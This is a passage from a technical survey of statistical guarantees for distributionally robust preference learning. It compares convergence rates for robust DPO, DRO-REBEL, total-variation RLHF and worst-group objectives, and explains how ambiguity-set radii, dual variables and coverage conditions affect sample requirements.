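The proof for ordinary DPO bounds the parameter error using the gradient of the loss, without taking a square root of the loss error. At the true parameter, the gradient of the sample loss is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, and its size is about β√(d/n) when measured relative to the spread of the feature differences. If the loss also has substantial curvature, its minimum must be close to the true parameter, and dividing the size of the gradient by the curvature bounds the distance.

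Xu and colleagues explain why they could not reuse the proof for ordinary DPO. In that proof, they write out the gradient of the loss and bound it directly. The same calculation fails for a worst-case loss because its gradient is not the worst case of the gradients.

### The same argument applied to a mean

A much simpler problem shows how much precision the loss-to-parameter argument loses. Suppose a variable X lies between 0 and 1, and a learner estimates its mean μ by minimising the average of (X − θ)². The minimiser is the sample mean, and the excess loss of any θ is exactly (θ − μ)².

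Here the gap between the sample loss and the true loss is linear in θ, so it is largest at θ = 0 or θ = 1. Applying Hoeffding's inequality at both ends bounds it by t = √(ln(4/δ) / 2n) for every θ at once. The excess loss is then at most 2t, and

|θₙ − μ| ≤ √(2t)

which is of order n^(-1/4). Yet Hoeffding's inequality applied directly to the sample mean gives an error of at most √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), which is of order n^(-1/2). With 10,000 observations and 95 per cent confidence, the indirect bound is 0.17 and the direct one 0.014. The indirect argument would need about 260 million observations to guarantee 0.014.

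The waste comes from bounding the gap separately at θₙ and at μ. Most of the gap is the same at both points, because a sample that makes one value of θ look good also makes nearby values look good. When we subtract one gap from the other, the common part cancels and leaves

2(θₙ − μ)(X̄ − μ)

where X̄ is the sample mean. This shrinks as θₙ approaches μ. Comparing it with the excess loss (θₙ − μ)² gives |θₙ − μ| ≤ 2|X̄ − μ|, which restores the n^(-1/2) rate. Statisticians call this kind of argument localisation, because it measures fluctuations only near the optimum.

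Adding a fixed amount of robustness does not change the rate in this problem. Suppose an adversary may move the data anywhere on the line, within a Wasserstein distance ρ of order 2. The worst-case loss is then

(√(Var(X) + (μ − θ)²) + ρ)²

For every ρ, the minimum is at θ = μ, so the robust estimator is again the sample mean and its error falls as n^(-1/2). The loss-to-parameter argument would still give a rate of n^(-1/4).

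This shows that the argument produces n^(-1/4) even where the true rate is n^(-1/2), so a bound obtained this way is not evidence that robustness slows learning. None of this proves a faster rate for robust DPO, but Xu and colleagues do not prove a lower bound that would rule one out.

### A missing step in the slow proof

In the April 2026 version of *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sharan Sahu and Martin Wells point out another gap in the original proof. Hoeffding's inequality holds for a θ fixed before anyone sees the data, but the proof applies it at θₙ, which the learner chose because its loss on this sample was low. Among 1,000 equally good and unrelated policies, the one with the best sample average will typically look better than it is by about three standard errors. The dual variable also depends on the sample.

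Sahu and Wells fill the gap by placing a fine grid over the parameters and the Lagrange multiplier, applying Hoeffding's inequality at every grid point, and using the smoothness of the loss to control it between grid points. Their squared error is of order √(d log n / n), where d is the number of features, so the error is of order (d log n / n)^(1/4). The exponent of n is unchanged, but the bound now depends on d.

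The original bound seemed not to depend on d, which Sahu and Wells call misleading because coverage typically worsens as features are added. Under the normalisation, each x has length at most 2, so the eigenvalues of the average xxᵀ sum to at most 4, and the smallest is at most 4/d. The original bound requires a sample size proportional to 1/κ², so even with the best possible coverage, ten times as many features would need a hundred times as many comparisons.

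The gradient proof for ordinary DPO avoids the problem, because the true parameter doesn't depend on the sample.

### Controlling the gradient of a worst case

Sahu and Wells then recover the faster rate for a different loss. They start from REBEL, which trains a policy in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates two answers to each prompt, and a reward function scores them. A least-squares regression fits the change in the policy's log-probabilities to the difference in scores. The robust version, DRO-REBEL, minimises the worst-case squared error over an ambiguity set.

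For Wasserstein sets, they get around the obstacle that stopped Xu and colleagues by following the adversary's moves. At a given price, the adversary moves each data point to the place where the loss minus the transport cost is highest. One can hold those moves fixed and average the ordinary gradients at the new locations, and the result is a valid gradient of the worst-case loss. (More precisely, it is a subgradient, since the worst case may have kinks.)

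At θ₀, the price is the only part of this expression that the learner must fit to the data, and it is a single number in a bounded interval. The proof therefore needs a bound that holds for all prices, which is much easier to prove than one that holds for all d-dimensional parameters. The sample gradient at θ₀ differs from its true value by about √(d/n), and the curvature implies that the parameter error is of the same order. The radius can stay fixed, whereas a 2025 version of the paper relied on shrinking radii.

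The proof for KL sets uses localisation, as in the mean example, to show that the excess worst-case loss is of order d log n / n rather than n^(-1/2). Taking the square root therefore gives a parameter error of order √(d/n), up to logarithms, instead of n^(-1/4).

These results rest on several conditions:

- Rewards are linear in known features, policies are log-linear, and the parameters of both are bounded.
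- Coverage holds with the same κ for every distribution in the ambiguity set and in every round of training.
- For Wasserstein sets, the price has a known upper limit, each round's batch has a minimum size, and the data space and the loss satisfy regularity conditions. The gradients at the moved data points must also vary smoothly with the price, which can fail if a small change in price makes the adversary jump to a very different comparison.
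- For KL sets, the corresponding dual variable stays between two fixed positive limits, and the observed reward differences contain some noise.

The data also differ from those in DPO. In DRO-REBEL, n is the number of answer pairs scored in one round. If the scores come from a reward model trained on human comparisons, n does not include the comparisons used to train that model.

It is not yet settled whether the rate extends to robust DPO. The paper's introduction lists it as a result for both Wasserstein DPO and KL DPO, but the discussion and conclusion present it only as a conjecture that depends on verifying strong convexity and the smoothness conditions for the DPO loss. Xu and colleagues have already proved strong convexity of the true robust loss, so most of the remaining work is verifying the smoothness conditions. The n^(-1/4) rate was therefore an artifact of the proof for the squared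 loss, and the same is likely but unproved for the DPO loss.

### A bound for total variation

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses total variation distance and bounds the excess worst-case loss instead of the parameter error. Its algorithm fits a linear reward model by gradient descent on small batches of comparisons. For each batch, it finds the weights within total variation distance ρ that give the highest loss, then takes a gradient step on the reweighted loss.

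According to their theorem, the expected excess loss falls to order ε after about 1/ε² steps, with batches of about F²(1 + 2ρ)²/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, where F is the maximum length of the reward parameters. They state the same orders for a robust version of DPO. A separate robust policy-optimisation step needs about log(1/ε) iterations, but each iteration uses about 1/ε⁴ samples.

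The number of labels this requires depends on where the batches come from. If every batch contains new comparisons, the reward model needs about 1/ε⁴ labels in total. If the algorithm keeps drawing from one stored dataset, it needs far fewer, but the theorem then covers only the worst case around that dataset, and extending the result to the population requires a separate bound.

The theorem is also hard to reconcile with Li's result that, under total variation, no amount of data is enough for every problem. The proof relies on the claim that the worst-case loss on a batch of n comparisons is within order √(log n / n) of the true worst-case loss. An example with a single-feature reward shows that this claim cannot hold with the same constant for all distributions.

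Suppose the answers in common comparisons differ by 0.2 in that feature, and labellers choose the higher one 70 per cent of the time. In a few comparisons, too rare to appear in any batch, the answers differ by 2. With ρ = 0.1, the learner fits a reward parameter of about 2.0 to the batches. The true adversary can shift 10 per cent of the probability onto rare comparisons in which the labeller chose the lower answer. The loss on those is about 4.1, which brings the worst-case loss to 0.99, compared with 0.69 for a parameter of zero. Larger batches help only once they contain the rare comparisons, so the constants in the theorem must depend on how rare those are.

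### Faster rates when few decisions are close

Under some conditions, the error of worst-case learning can shrink faster than n^(-1/2). *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, published by Debmalya Mandal in October 2026, studies policies that decide whom to treat, learned from records of people who did or did not receive the treatment. The adversary can change the mix of people, within an f-divergence ball, but not the average effect τ(x) of the treatment on people with characteristics x. The error is the best achievable worst-case value minus the learned policy's worst-case value.

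Replacing P with the sample limits the convergence rate. The adversary exploits noise in the sample as well as real differences between people, which biases the estimated worst-case value by up to order n^(-1/2). Mandal's algorithm reduces this bias by splitting the data, estimating the dual variables for each policy on one part and choosing among policies on another. Near the optimum, the error in the value scales with the square of the error in the dual variables, so a dual error of order n^(-1/2) leaves a bias of about 1/n at the best policy.

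The rest of the gain comes from a margin condition, which limits how many people have a treatment effect near zero:

P(|τ(X)| ≤ t) ≤ (t/c)^α, for t between 0 and some constant c

A larger α means fewer close decisions. The main part of the shortfall is then of order

n^(-(1+α)/(2+α)), up to logarithms

When α = 1, the rate is n^(-2/3), so halving the shortfall takes 2.8 times as much data instead of four times as much. As α grows, the rate approaches 1/n.

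To see where the exponent comes from, let D be the share of people on whom the learned policy and the best policy disagree. Sampling noise in the comparison of the two policies is about √(D/n), because they differ only on those people. Under the margin condition, few people have effects near zero, so the shortfall is at least of order D^((1+α)/α). Setting the two expressions equal gives D of order n^(-α/(2+α)), and substituting this back gives the rate. The theorem also has a second term, from errors in the estimated outcomes and treatment probabilities, which must shrink at least as fast for the improvement to show.

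The theorem also assumes that the available policies include the rule "treat exactly when τ(x) is positive". That rule is best for each person separately, so it is best for every mix of people. Shift pessimism therefore does not change which policy is best. The fast rate does not cover problems where protecting against a shift means giving up some average performance.

For χ² balls, the result holds only if ρ ≤ σ₀/(4√2·M), where M is the largest possible size of the treatment effect and σ₀ is a lower bound on the standard deviation of |τ(X)|. Since |τ(X)| lies between 0 and M, σ₀ is at most M/2, so the radius ρ is at most about 0.09. For KL balls, the paper does not limit the radius but assumes that a dual variable stays above a positive constant. For conditional value-at-risk, Mandal leaves open whether a fast rate is possible, because the dual problem lacks the curvature that the proof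 needs.

### How fast rates coexist with the exponential lower bound

The previous section showed that a KL ball of fixed radius can require exponentially many samples. The fast rates for KL balls hold because their assumptions remove the hardest problems or put the cost of those problems into a constant. Most of this happens through the dual variable λ in the formula

worst-case risk = minimum over λ > 0 of: λρ + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)]

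At the minimum, the adversary weights each outcome in proportion to exp(ℓ/λ), so a small λ makes the weights extreme. If losses lie between 0 and 1, one outcome's weight can be at most e^(1/λ) times another's. A positive lower limit on λ therefore limits how extreme the weights can get, much as the hard cap on weights does in conditional value-at-risk.

The harmful-reply example shows what such a limit rules out. The table uses ρ = 1/2 and a loss of 1 for harm and 0 otherwise.

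| True probability of harm | Worst-case probability | λ | Relative weight e^(1/λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 0.30 | 28 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.6% | 0.15 | 940 |
| 1 in a million | 5.1% | 0.092 | 53,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 3.5% | 0.066 | 3.7 million |

A theorem that assumes λ is at least 0.1 doesn't cover the last two rows. Lowering the limit to include them makes the constants larger. In the bound for KL DPO, the number of samples needed for a given error is proportional to exp(K/λ_min), where λ_min is the assumed lower limit. With a loss range of 1, this is the factor in the last column. The constant in the fast rate for DRO-REBEL contains at least the square of the corresponding factor, and for the last row that square would exceed ten trillion.

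This growth matches the lower bound. In the table, 1/λ is close to 1 + ρ/q, where q is the worst-case probability of harm. To detect worst-case harm as small as ε, a learner must therefore allow for weights of about e^(ρ/ε). Li's theorem also contains an exponential in ρ/ε.

Xu and colleagues describe the limits on λ as "universal constants", but the table shows that they depend on the data distribution. They also depend on the radius. A developer who doesn't know how rare a harm is also doesn't know λ_min. Sahu and Wells conclude that robustness in REBEL doesn't worsen its statistical performance, which is true of the exponent for a fixed λ_min but not of the constant.

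Mandal's October 2026 paper also contains a basic n^(-1/2) bound for KL balls, with a factor of e^ρ and no limit on λ. That bound cannot hold for every bounded problem. Suppose treatment helps everyone in the data, but there may be a very rare group that it harms by the same amount. One policy treats everybody, while a more cautious one never treats the rare group but also treats everyone else slightly less often, which lowers its value by q. If the group doesn't exist, the cautious policy falls short by q. If the group makes up 1/(2n) of the population and the adversary can raise its share to q, treating everybody falls short by q. The sample looks the same in both cases with probability at least one half, even if the learner knows every treatment effect. Some shortfall of size q therefore remains likely, and for KL balls q falls only as 1/log n.

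Coverage excludes a different set of problems. If only a fraction e of the comparisons carry information about some feature direction, κ is at most 4e, so a fixed κ rules out directions that appear only in rare data. The requirement is stricter still because coverage must hold for every distribution in the ambiguity set, including any that omit those comparisons altogether. Omitting them gives a KL divergence of log(1/(1 − e)), so with ρ = 1/2 the set includes distributions that leave out any group making up less than 39 per cent of the data. The condition is easier to meet when most comparisons carry some information about every feature, and harder when topics have features of their own.

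In the example with 400 comparisons, 5 per cent concern medicine. If medical answers have a feature of their own, coverage fails once ρ reaches 0.051, and neither the slow nor the fast theorem for KL balls applies. At any smaller radius, the share of medical requests can rise to at most about 13 per cent.

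## The size of the ambiguity set: protection against estimation speed

The theorems in the previous section keep the radius fixed as data accumulate. Sahu and Wells (2025) let it shrink in the September 2025 version of their paper, *DRO-REBEL*. They argued that a ball large enough to contain the nominal distribution slows learning to a rate of n^(-1/4). For χ² balls over a fixed number of groups, a short calculation gives n^(-1/2) instead. Wasserstein balls do slow learning, but the rate depends on the dimension of the data and can be much worse than n^(-1/4).

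### One radius for sampling error, another for shift

In the example with 400 comparisons, 5 per cent of the data concern medicine. If the ambiguity set is a χ² ball containing every Q for which the average of (dQ/dP − 1)² is at most ε (twice the earlier ρ), the adversary can raise a group's share from p to p + √(εp(1 − p)).

If the developer worries only about sampling error, a radius of ε = 2.7/n gives about 90 per cent coverage, because the ball then extends 1.64 standard errors to each side of the observed share. The adversary can then raise the share of medicine to 6.8 per cent with 400 comparisons, but only to 5.2 per cent with 40,000 comparisons and the same observed share.

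Suppose instead that 20 per cent of users' requests will concern medicine. A ball that includes this population needs an ε of about 0.47, however many comparisons the developer has. That is 70 times the sampling radius at 400 comparisons and 7,000 times at 40,000. A shrinking ball can therefore keep its radius coverage while losing its protection against a real shift.

Blanchet and Shapiro (2023), in *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, work out how a shrinking radius affects the solution. For smooth f-divergences such as χ² and KL, when the radius is small,

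worst-case loss ≈ average loss + √(κε) · (standard deviation of the loss)

where κ is 1 for χ² and 2 for KL. The extra term pulls the solution toward parameters with less variable losses, and the pull is proportional to √ε. Sampling noise moves the solution by about n^(-1/2), so the pull and the noise are of the same order when ε is about 1/n.

- If ε shrinks faster than 1/n, robustness makes no difference in large samples.
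- If ε = c/n, the robust solution still approaches the ordinary optimum at n^(-1/2), with an added bias proportional to √c.
- If ε shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the bias outweighs the noise and the error falls only as √ε.

These are limits for a fixed P, and they assume a bounded loss and a single optimum with enough curvature around it.

### The 2025 bound and its extra term

Let θ_ε minimise the true worst-case loss at radius ε, and let θₙ minimise the worst-case loss around the sample. Sahu and Wells prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

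‖θₙ − θ_ε‖ ≤ C₁ · (L/α) · √(log(1/δ)/n) + C₂ · √(Δₙ/α)

Here L limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters, α is the curvature of the worst-case loss, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Δₙ is an upper limit on the gap between the worst-case loss and the average loss that must hold for every θ, in both the population and the sample. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the second is the error that robustness appears to add.

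The second term falls as n^(-1/2) only if Δₙ falls as 1/n. For χ² and KL balls the gap is proportional to √ε, so the radius has to shrink as n^(-2). For Wasserstein and total variation balls the gap is proportional to ε, so the radius has to shrink as 1/n. The paper compares these fast radii with the ones it considers large enough for radius coverage:

| Distance | Radius for radius coverage | Radius for the n^(-1/2) bound |
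|---|---|---|
| χ² and KL | n^(-1) | n^(-2) |
| Total variation | n^(-1/2) | n^(-1) |
| Wasserstein, d dimensions | n^(-1/d) | n^(-1) |
| Smoothed or entropic Wasserstein | n^(-1/2) | n^(-1) |

At the radii that allow fast estimation, the method is almost ordinary training, as Sahu and Wells acknowledge. In the medical example, with ε = 1/n² and 400 comparisons, the adversary can raise the share of medicine only from 5 per cent to 5.05 per cent. The paper also states n^(-1/2) rates for Wasserstein DPO and KL DPO and presents them as closing the gap that Xu and colleagues left open. Those rates hold only for balls that shrink towards zero as the sample grows, whereas Xu and colleagues analysed balls of fixed size.

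At the larger radii for χ², KL and total variation, Δₙ is of order n^(-1/2), so the second term is of order n^(-1/4). The paper presents the n^(-1/4) limit under radius coverage as proved in its list of contributions, but only as a hypothesis in its discussion of the radii.

### The simulation

To measure the trade-off, Sahu and Wells simulated data from 15 groups and trained a log-linear policy in 12 dimensions with a squared loss. The adversary could change only the groups' shares, within a χ² ball. They used three calibrated radii, 13.3/n, 21.1/n and 23.7/n, with target radius coverage of 50, 90 and 95 per cent, and a fast radius of 0.7/n². At each of five sample sizes from 1,000 to 16,000, they drew the group shares 120 times to measure radius coverage and trained eight models to measure parameter error.

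With the calibrated radii, measured radius coverage stayed close to its 50, 90 or 95 per cent target at every sample size. With the fast radius, coverage fell far below these targets because, at n = 1,000, that radius is about 19,000 times smaller than the one calibrated to 50 per cent. The authors describe the parameter error as falling at a rate that slows toward n^(-1/4) with the calibrated radii and is closer to n^(-1/2) with the fast one.

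They also report that "excess worst-case risk" rises with the radius when n = 16,000. They define it as a model's worst-case loss minus its average loss, and they enlarge the evaluation ball along with the training ball. A model that never changed would show the same rise, because a larger ball gives the adversary more distributions to choose from. So the rise is not evidence that robust training made the models worse.

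### Two objectives that the data cannot separate

Sahu and Wells also prove a lower bound with the same two terms as their upper bound. To obtain the √(Δₙ/α) term, they take a P that always produces the same data point. They construct two objectives, each a small perturbation of the ordinary average loss, whose minima lie about √(Δₙ/α) apart. The data are identical under both objectives, so no estimator can use them to determine which minimum is the correct one.

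A learner that knows its own loss, divergence and radius doesn't face this ambiguity. Once those are fixed, the worst-case loss depends only on P, so the learner has nothing else to estimate. In this construction every observation is the same point, so the sample identifies P completely. A χ² or KL ball around a point mass contains only that distribution, so the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss and the learner can minimise it exactly. A Wasserstein ball around the point mass contains other distributions, but the learner can compute the worst of them without statistical error.

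The lower bound shows that nobody can improve the general theorem using only its stated assumptions, which limit the size of the gap Δₙ but not its shape. The bound does not show whether radius coverage slows down a learner that knows its objective.

### How far the robust optimum moves

We can answer this for χ² balls with a direct calculation that is not in the paper. Let R(θ) be the average loss under P, and suppose it is α-strongly convex with minimiser θ₀, so that R(θ) − R(θ₀) ≥ (α/2)‖θ − θ₀‖². Let S(θ) be the extra loss the adversary can add at θ. The robust optimum θ_ε minimises R + S.

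1. **Compare the extra losses.** Let Q be the worst distribution for θ₀. Q is also available to the adversary at θ_ε, so S(θ₀) − S(θ_ε) is at most the average under P of (dQ/dP − 1) times the difference between the two losses.
2. **Apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.** The average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares. The first factor has a root mean square of at most √ε. The second is at most L‖θ_ε − θ₀‖, because the loss is L-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance in θ. Hence S(θ₀) − S(θ_ε) ≤ L√ε · ‖θ_ε − θ₀‖.
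3. **Use the curvature.** Since θ_ε minimises R + S, R(θ_ε) − R(θ₀) is at most S(θ₀) − S(θ_ε). It is also at least (α/2)‖θ_ε − θ₀‖².

Combining the last two steps gives

‖θ_ε − θ₀‖ ≤ 2L√ε/α

With ε = c/n, the two optima are at most 2L√c/(α√n) apart. If the sample loss is also strongly convex, the same bound holds for the distance between the robust and ordinary estimates. The ordinary estimate is within order n^(-1/2) of θ₀, so the robust estimate is within order n^(-1/2) of both θ₀ and θ_ε.

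The n^(-1/4) term comes from bounding the size of S separately at each point, which loses precision in the same way as the proof that gives the slow rate for robust DPO.

Suppose, for example, that 80 per cent of people want answers at 0 on a scale of formality, 20 per cent want them at 1, and the loss is the squared distance. The ordinary optimum is 0.2. The adversary can raise the minority's share to 0.2 + 0.4√ε, and the robust optimum equals that share. The table uses ε = 2.7/n, for 90 per cent radius coverage, and omits the constant C₂ from the last column.

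| Sample size n | Actual distance between optima | √(Δₙ/α) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.0021 | 0.032 |
| 10 million | 0.00021 | 0.010 |

In a sample, the robust solution is the upper end of a 90 per cent confidence interval for the minority's share, and the width of that interval shrinks as n^(-1/2).

Sahu and Wells cite the limit theorems of Blanchet and Shapiro to support their trade-off, but at ε = c/n those theorems also give a rate of n^(-1/2). The 2026 result for fixed radii is also evidence against the trade-off, since a fixed ball is eventually larger than any shrinking one.

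Radius coverage still requires more data, because the sample size needed to keep the bias below a chosen level is proportional to the constant c. The value of c needed for a given radius coverage grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups. At 95 per cent coverage, it is 3.8 for two groups, 23.7 for 15 and about 124 for 101.

### Why the simulated slopes might differ

The calculation applies to the simulation as long as the parameters stay in a bounded region, where the squared loss is Lipschitz. The error with the calibrated radii must therefore eventually fall as n^(-1/2). The authors attribute the slower decline to a bias of order ε^(1/4), but ε^(1/4) is the order of their upper bound, and the true bias is at most of order ε^(1/2).

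The simulation may not have reached large enough samples. Between 1,000 and 16,000 observations, an n^(-1/2) error falls by a factor of four and an n^(-1/4) error by a factor of two. At n = 1,000, the ball for 90 per cent radius coverage is still large enough to let the adversary raise a group's share from 6.7 to 10.3 per cent. With changes this big, the bias need not grow in proportion to √ε. In the formality example, it stops growing once both groups have the same loss. If something similar limits the bias at the smaller sample sizes, the fitted slope will be too shallow. This explanation is untested, and running the same simulation with a million observations would be a good check.

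### Balls that can never contain the truth

The 1/n radius for χ² and KL balls assumes that the data can take only finitely many values. The adversary can only reweight the observed data points, which have total probability zero under a continuous distribution. Zeng and Lam (2021) point out in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that such a ball therefore never contains a continuous P, whatever its radius.

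Total variation has a similar problem, because the distance between a sample and a continuous distribution is always 1, the largest possible value. Sahu and Wells take their n^(-1/2) radius from an inequality about cumulative distribution functions, but that inequality doesn't bound total variation. Text is discrete, but a dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and answers, so the problem remains in practice. Sahu and Wells's simulation avoids the problem by reweighting 15 groups instead of individual data points.

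For data with m possible values, Zeng and Lam prove that a χ² radius of about m/n gives an excess loss of order n^(-1/2). Their proof requires at least 10⁶m²/(p_min³δ²) observations, where p_min is the probability of the rarest value and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For 15 equally likely values and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 300 trillion observations, though the requirement is almost certainly an artifact of the proof. For continuous data, they suggest centring the ball on a smoothed estimate of P, but they expect this to slow the rate of convergence.

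A developer often needs only a certificate, meaning a worst-case loss at least as high as the chosen policy's actual loss under P. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that the radius needed for a valid certificate is never larger than the radius needed to contain P, because a ball that contains P always gives a valid certificate. A ball that misses P may still give one.

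For χ² balls the two radii can differ greatly. With ε = 2.7/n, the worst-case loss of a fixed policy is its sample average plus 1.64 standard errors, which is the usual one-sided 95 per cent confidence limit. In large samples the certificate is therefore valid about 95 per cent of the time, even if the data are continuous and radius coverage is zero.

Under Blanchet and Shapiro's conditions, the same radius also works in large samples for a policy learned from the data. Their theorem implies that the minimum worst-case loss exceeds the best achievable average loss with a probability approaching 95 per cent, and the learned policy's average loss is about 1/n above the best. With the simulation's 15 groups, the radius must be almost nine times as large for the ambiguity set to contain the true distribution with 95 per cent probability.

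### Wasserstein balls and dimension

A Wasserstein ball can contain a continuous P because its adversary can move data points elsewhere. The radius it needs depends heavily on the dimension d of the data. Suppose P is uniform over the d-dimensional unit cube. Turning the sample into P means moving probability from the n data points to every part of the cube, so the Wasserstein distance is at least the average distance from a random point in the cube to the nearest data point. Neighbourhoods of width r around the data points cover a volume of at most about n·r^d, so covering most of the cube takes an r of about n^(-1/d).

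Halving that radius takes 2^d times as much data, or 4,096 times as much for d = 12. Zeng and Lam prove that with a radius of order n^(-1/max(d, 2)), the excess loss of the robust solution is at most of the same order. The bound's advantage is that it depends only on the loss of the best model, not on how many other models the learner could have chosen.

Blanchet and Shapiro show that the critical Wasserstein radius is n^(-1/2) in any dimension d. When d is above 2, a radius of n^(-1/d) is larger, so the bias outweighs the sampling noise. The robust solution then approaches the ordinary optimum at a rate of only n^(-1/d), unless the robustness penalty is flat at that optimum. This rate is faster than n^(-1/4) for d = 3 and slower for d above 4.

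Any Wasserstein ball centred on the sample needs the n^(-1/d) radius to contain a P of this kind, but a learner interested only in the ordinary optimum can use a smaller ball. Blanchet and Shapiro recommend radii above the critical size only to people who expect conditions of use to differ substantially from the data, and who therefore intend to move away from the ordinary optimum. The 2026 result for fixed radii shows that a large ball need not slow the estimation of its own robust optimum.

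### Measuring only the differences that matter

Two distributions are close in the Wasserstein distance of order 1 only if every function whose slope is at most 1 has a similar average under both. In high dimensions there are so many such functions that the sample average is always far off for some of them. A distance based on fewer functions can allow a much smaller radius.

One option is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares distributions using only a class of smoother functions defined by a kernel, a measure of similarity between data points. With a Gaussian kernel, Zeng and Lam show that a radius of 3.45/√n is enough for the ambiguity set to contain the true distribution with 95 per cent probability, in any dimension. The excess loss is then at most 2M times the radius, where M measures the complexity of the best model's loss within the kernel's class. However, the Gaussian kernel's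 class contains no polynomial except zero, so it excludes the squared loss used in DRO-REBEL. For some losses outside the class, Zeng and Lam prove a bound that falls only as a power of log n.

In one of Zeng and Lam's simulations, robustness made learning much faster. With five parameters, 200 observations and very noisy data, ordinary training had an excess loss of around 10, while the robust method's was below 10^(-20). The setup strongly favoured robustness, because the best parameters had zero loss on every data point, while the losses of all others varied between data points. Zeng and Lam also chose the best radius from a grid.

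Another way to reduce the radius is to restrict how the adversary can change the data. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, assume that known equations generate each variable from its causes and an independent source of noise. Their adversary can change the noise but not the equations, and the radius needed to contain P then shrinks at a rate whose order doesn't depend on the dimension. To use this with preference data, a developer would need a causal model of how prompts, answers and judgements arise.

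*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) tailors the distance to the losses of the decisions available to the learner. For a broad range of problems, a radius of order n^(-1/2), up to logarithms, is enough for radius coverage. The excess loss falls at the same rate, which is no slower than for ordinary training, but this bound doesn't determine how fast the parameter estimates converge. Because the radius is so small, no distribution in the ball can raise the average loss of any available decision by much more than order n^(-1/2). The protection therefore covers sampling error but not a shift of fixed size.

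## Serving the worst-off group of people: the cost in labels

A developer who knows each labeller's group can guard against shift without choosing a radius. The adversary can pick any mixture of the k groups, including one group alone, but can't change the data within a group. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so no mixture has a higher loss than the worst single group, and the learner minimises the largest group loss.

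This adversary is weaker in one respect than the adversary in a KL ball. It can raise a group's share, but it can't single out rare events inside the group. Raising the share from 2 per cent to 100 multiplies the weight of the group's data by only 50. As with conditional value-at-risk, this limit on weights preserves the n^(-1/2) rate.

### Two objectives for preference data

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward r_u for each group u and then train one policy:

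maximise over π: (minimum over u of the average r_u under π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

If the developer doesn't know the groups, the method infers them. It assigns each labeller to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits the models, and repeats both steps.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst case directly to the DPO loss:

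minimise over π: maximum over g of L_DPO(π, D_g)

Here D_g contains the comparisons from group g. The prompt also includes the group's identity, so the policy can answer each group differently.

Both methods address a failure that more data can't fix. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on comparisons from two simulated groups with different preferences. As the ratio of majority to minority rose from 1:1 to 10:1, accuracy on the minority fell from 70 to 42 per cent. A shortage of minority labels alone would push accuracy towards 50 per cent, the level of guessing, so the lower figure suggests that the model was applying the majority's preferences to the minority. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the parameters of a single reward model stay a fixed distance from the minority's, even with unlimited data.

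The worst-case objective can leave the majority worse off. Suppose clarifying questions give every group zero reward, while direct answers give nine groups positive reward and the tenth negative reward. If the policy can't tell who is asking, the max-min policy asks everybody clarifying questions, however small the tenth group is, because any direct answer would push that group's reward below zero. Putting the group's identity in the prompt removes the conflict, but this isn't possible when group identity is hidden at the time of use, as *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) assumes. As a compromise, Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, maximise the target population's utility subject to a minimum level of welfare for a protected group.

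Each objective also needs a way to compare groups. With separate reward models, adding a constant to one group's reward can change which group counts as worst off without changing any predicted label. The DPO version avoids this problem but counts disagreement within a group as loss. If a group's members split 60 to 40, even a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.67. A group that splits 90 to 10 could have a loss of 0.33, but the objective gives it no weight until its loss also reaches 0.67. By then the policy predicts that group's favourite answer with a probability of only 51 per cent.

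Ramesh and colleagues prove that the excess worst-case loss of their algorithm falls as T^(-1/2), where T is the number of training steps on a fixed dataset. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how many labels the developer needs.

### A game that decides where to sample

The theory of multi-distribution learning covers how many labels a learner needs to bring its worst-group loss within ε of the best that a single model in its class can achieve. The learner can draw examples from any of the k groups.

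For one group and a finite class of |H| models, this takes about log|H|/ε² examples. A developer who fixes the budgets for k groups in advance needs k times as many, because any group might be the one with complicated preferences that the other groups' data don't reveal. Each budget must be large enough for that case.

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, in *On-Demand Sampling* (2022), replace the product with a sum:

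(log|H| + k · log(k/δ)) / ε², up to a constant

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Their algorithm is a repeated game. The learner holds a probability for each model, and the adversary holds a weight for each group. In each round:

1. The learner draws one new example from the current mixture of groups, evaluates every model on it, and multiplies each model's probability by exp(−η · loss), where η is a small step size.
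2. The adversary evaluates the learner's current mix of models on one example from every group, and multiplies each group's weight by exp(η · loss).
3. Both rescale their numbers to sum to 1.

Over many rounds, each side does almost as well as its best fixed choice in hindsight. The learner's average mix of models therefore performs close to the best possible for the worst-off group.

The adversary's step needs one example from each of the k groups. These k examples are a fair sample whatever the current weights are, so the algorithm reuses them for k rounds. The learner's step needs only one example, but it must be new each round because it is fair only for the current weights. Each round therefore uses about two new examples on average. Groups that the current models already serve well lose weight, so most of the learner's examples come from groups where the models do badly.

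Haghtalab and colleagues also prove a lower bound of nearly the same form. For infinite classes, log|H| is replaced by the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) and *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) independently prove upper bounds of about (d + k)/ε², which match the lower bound up to smaller factors.

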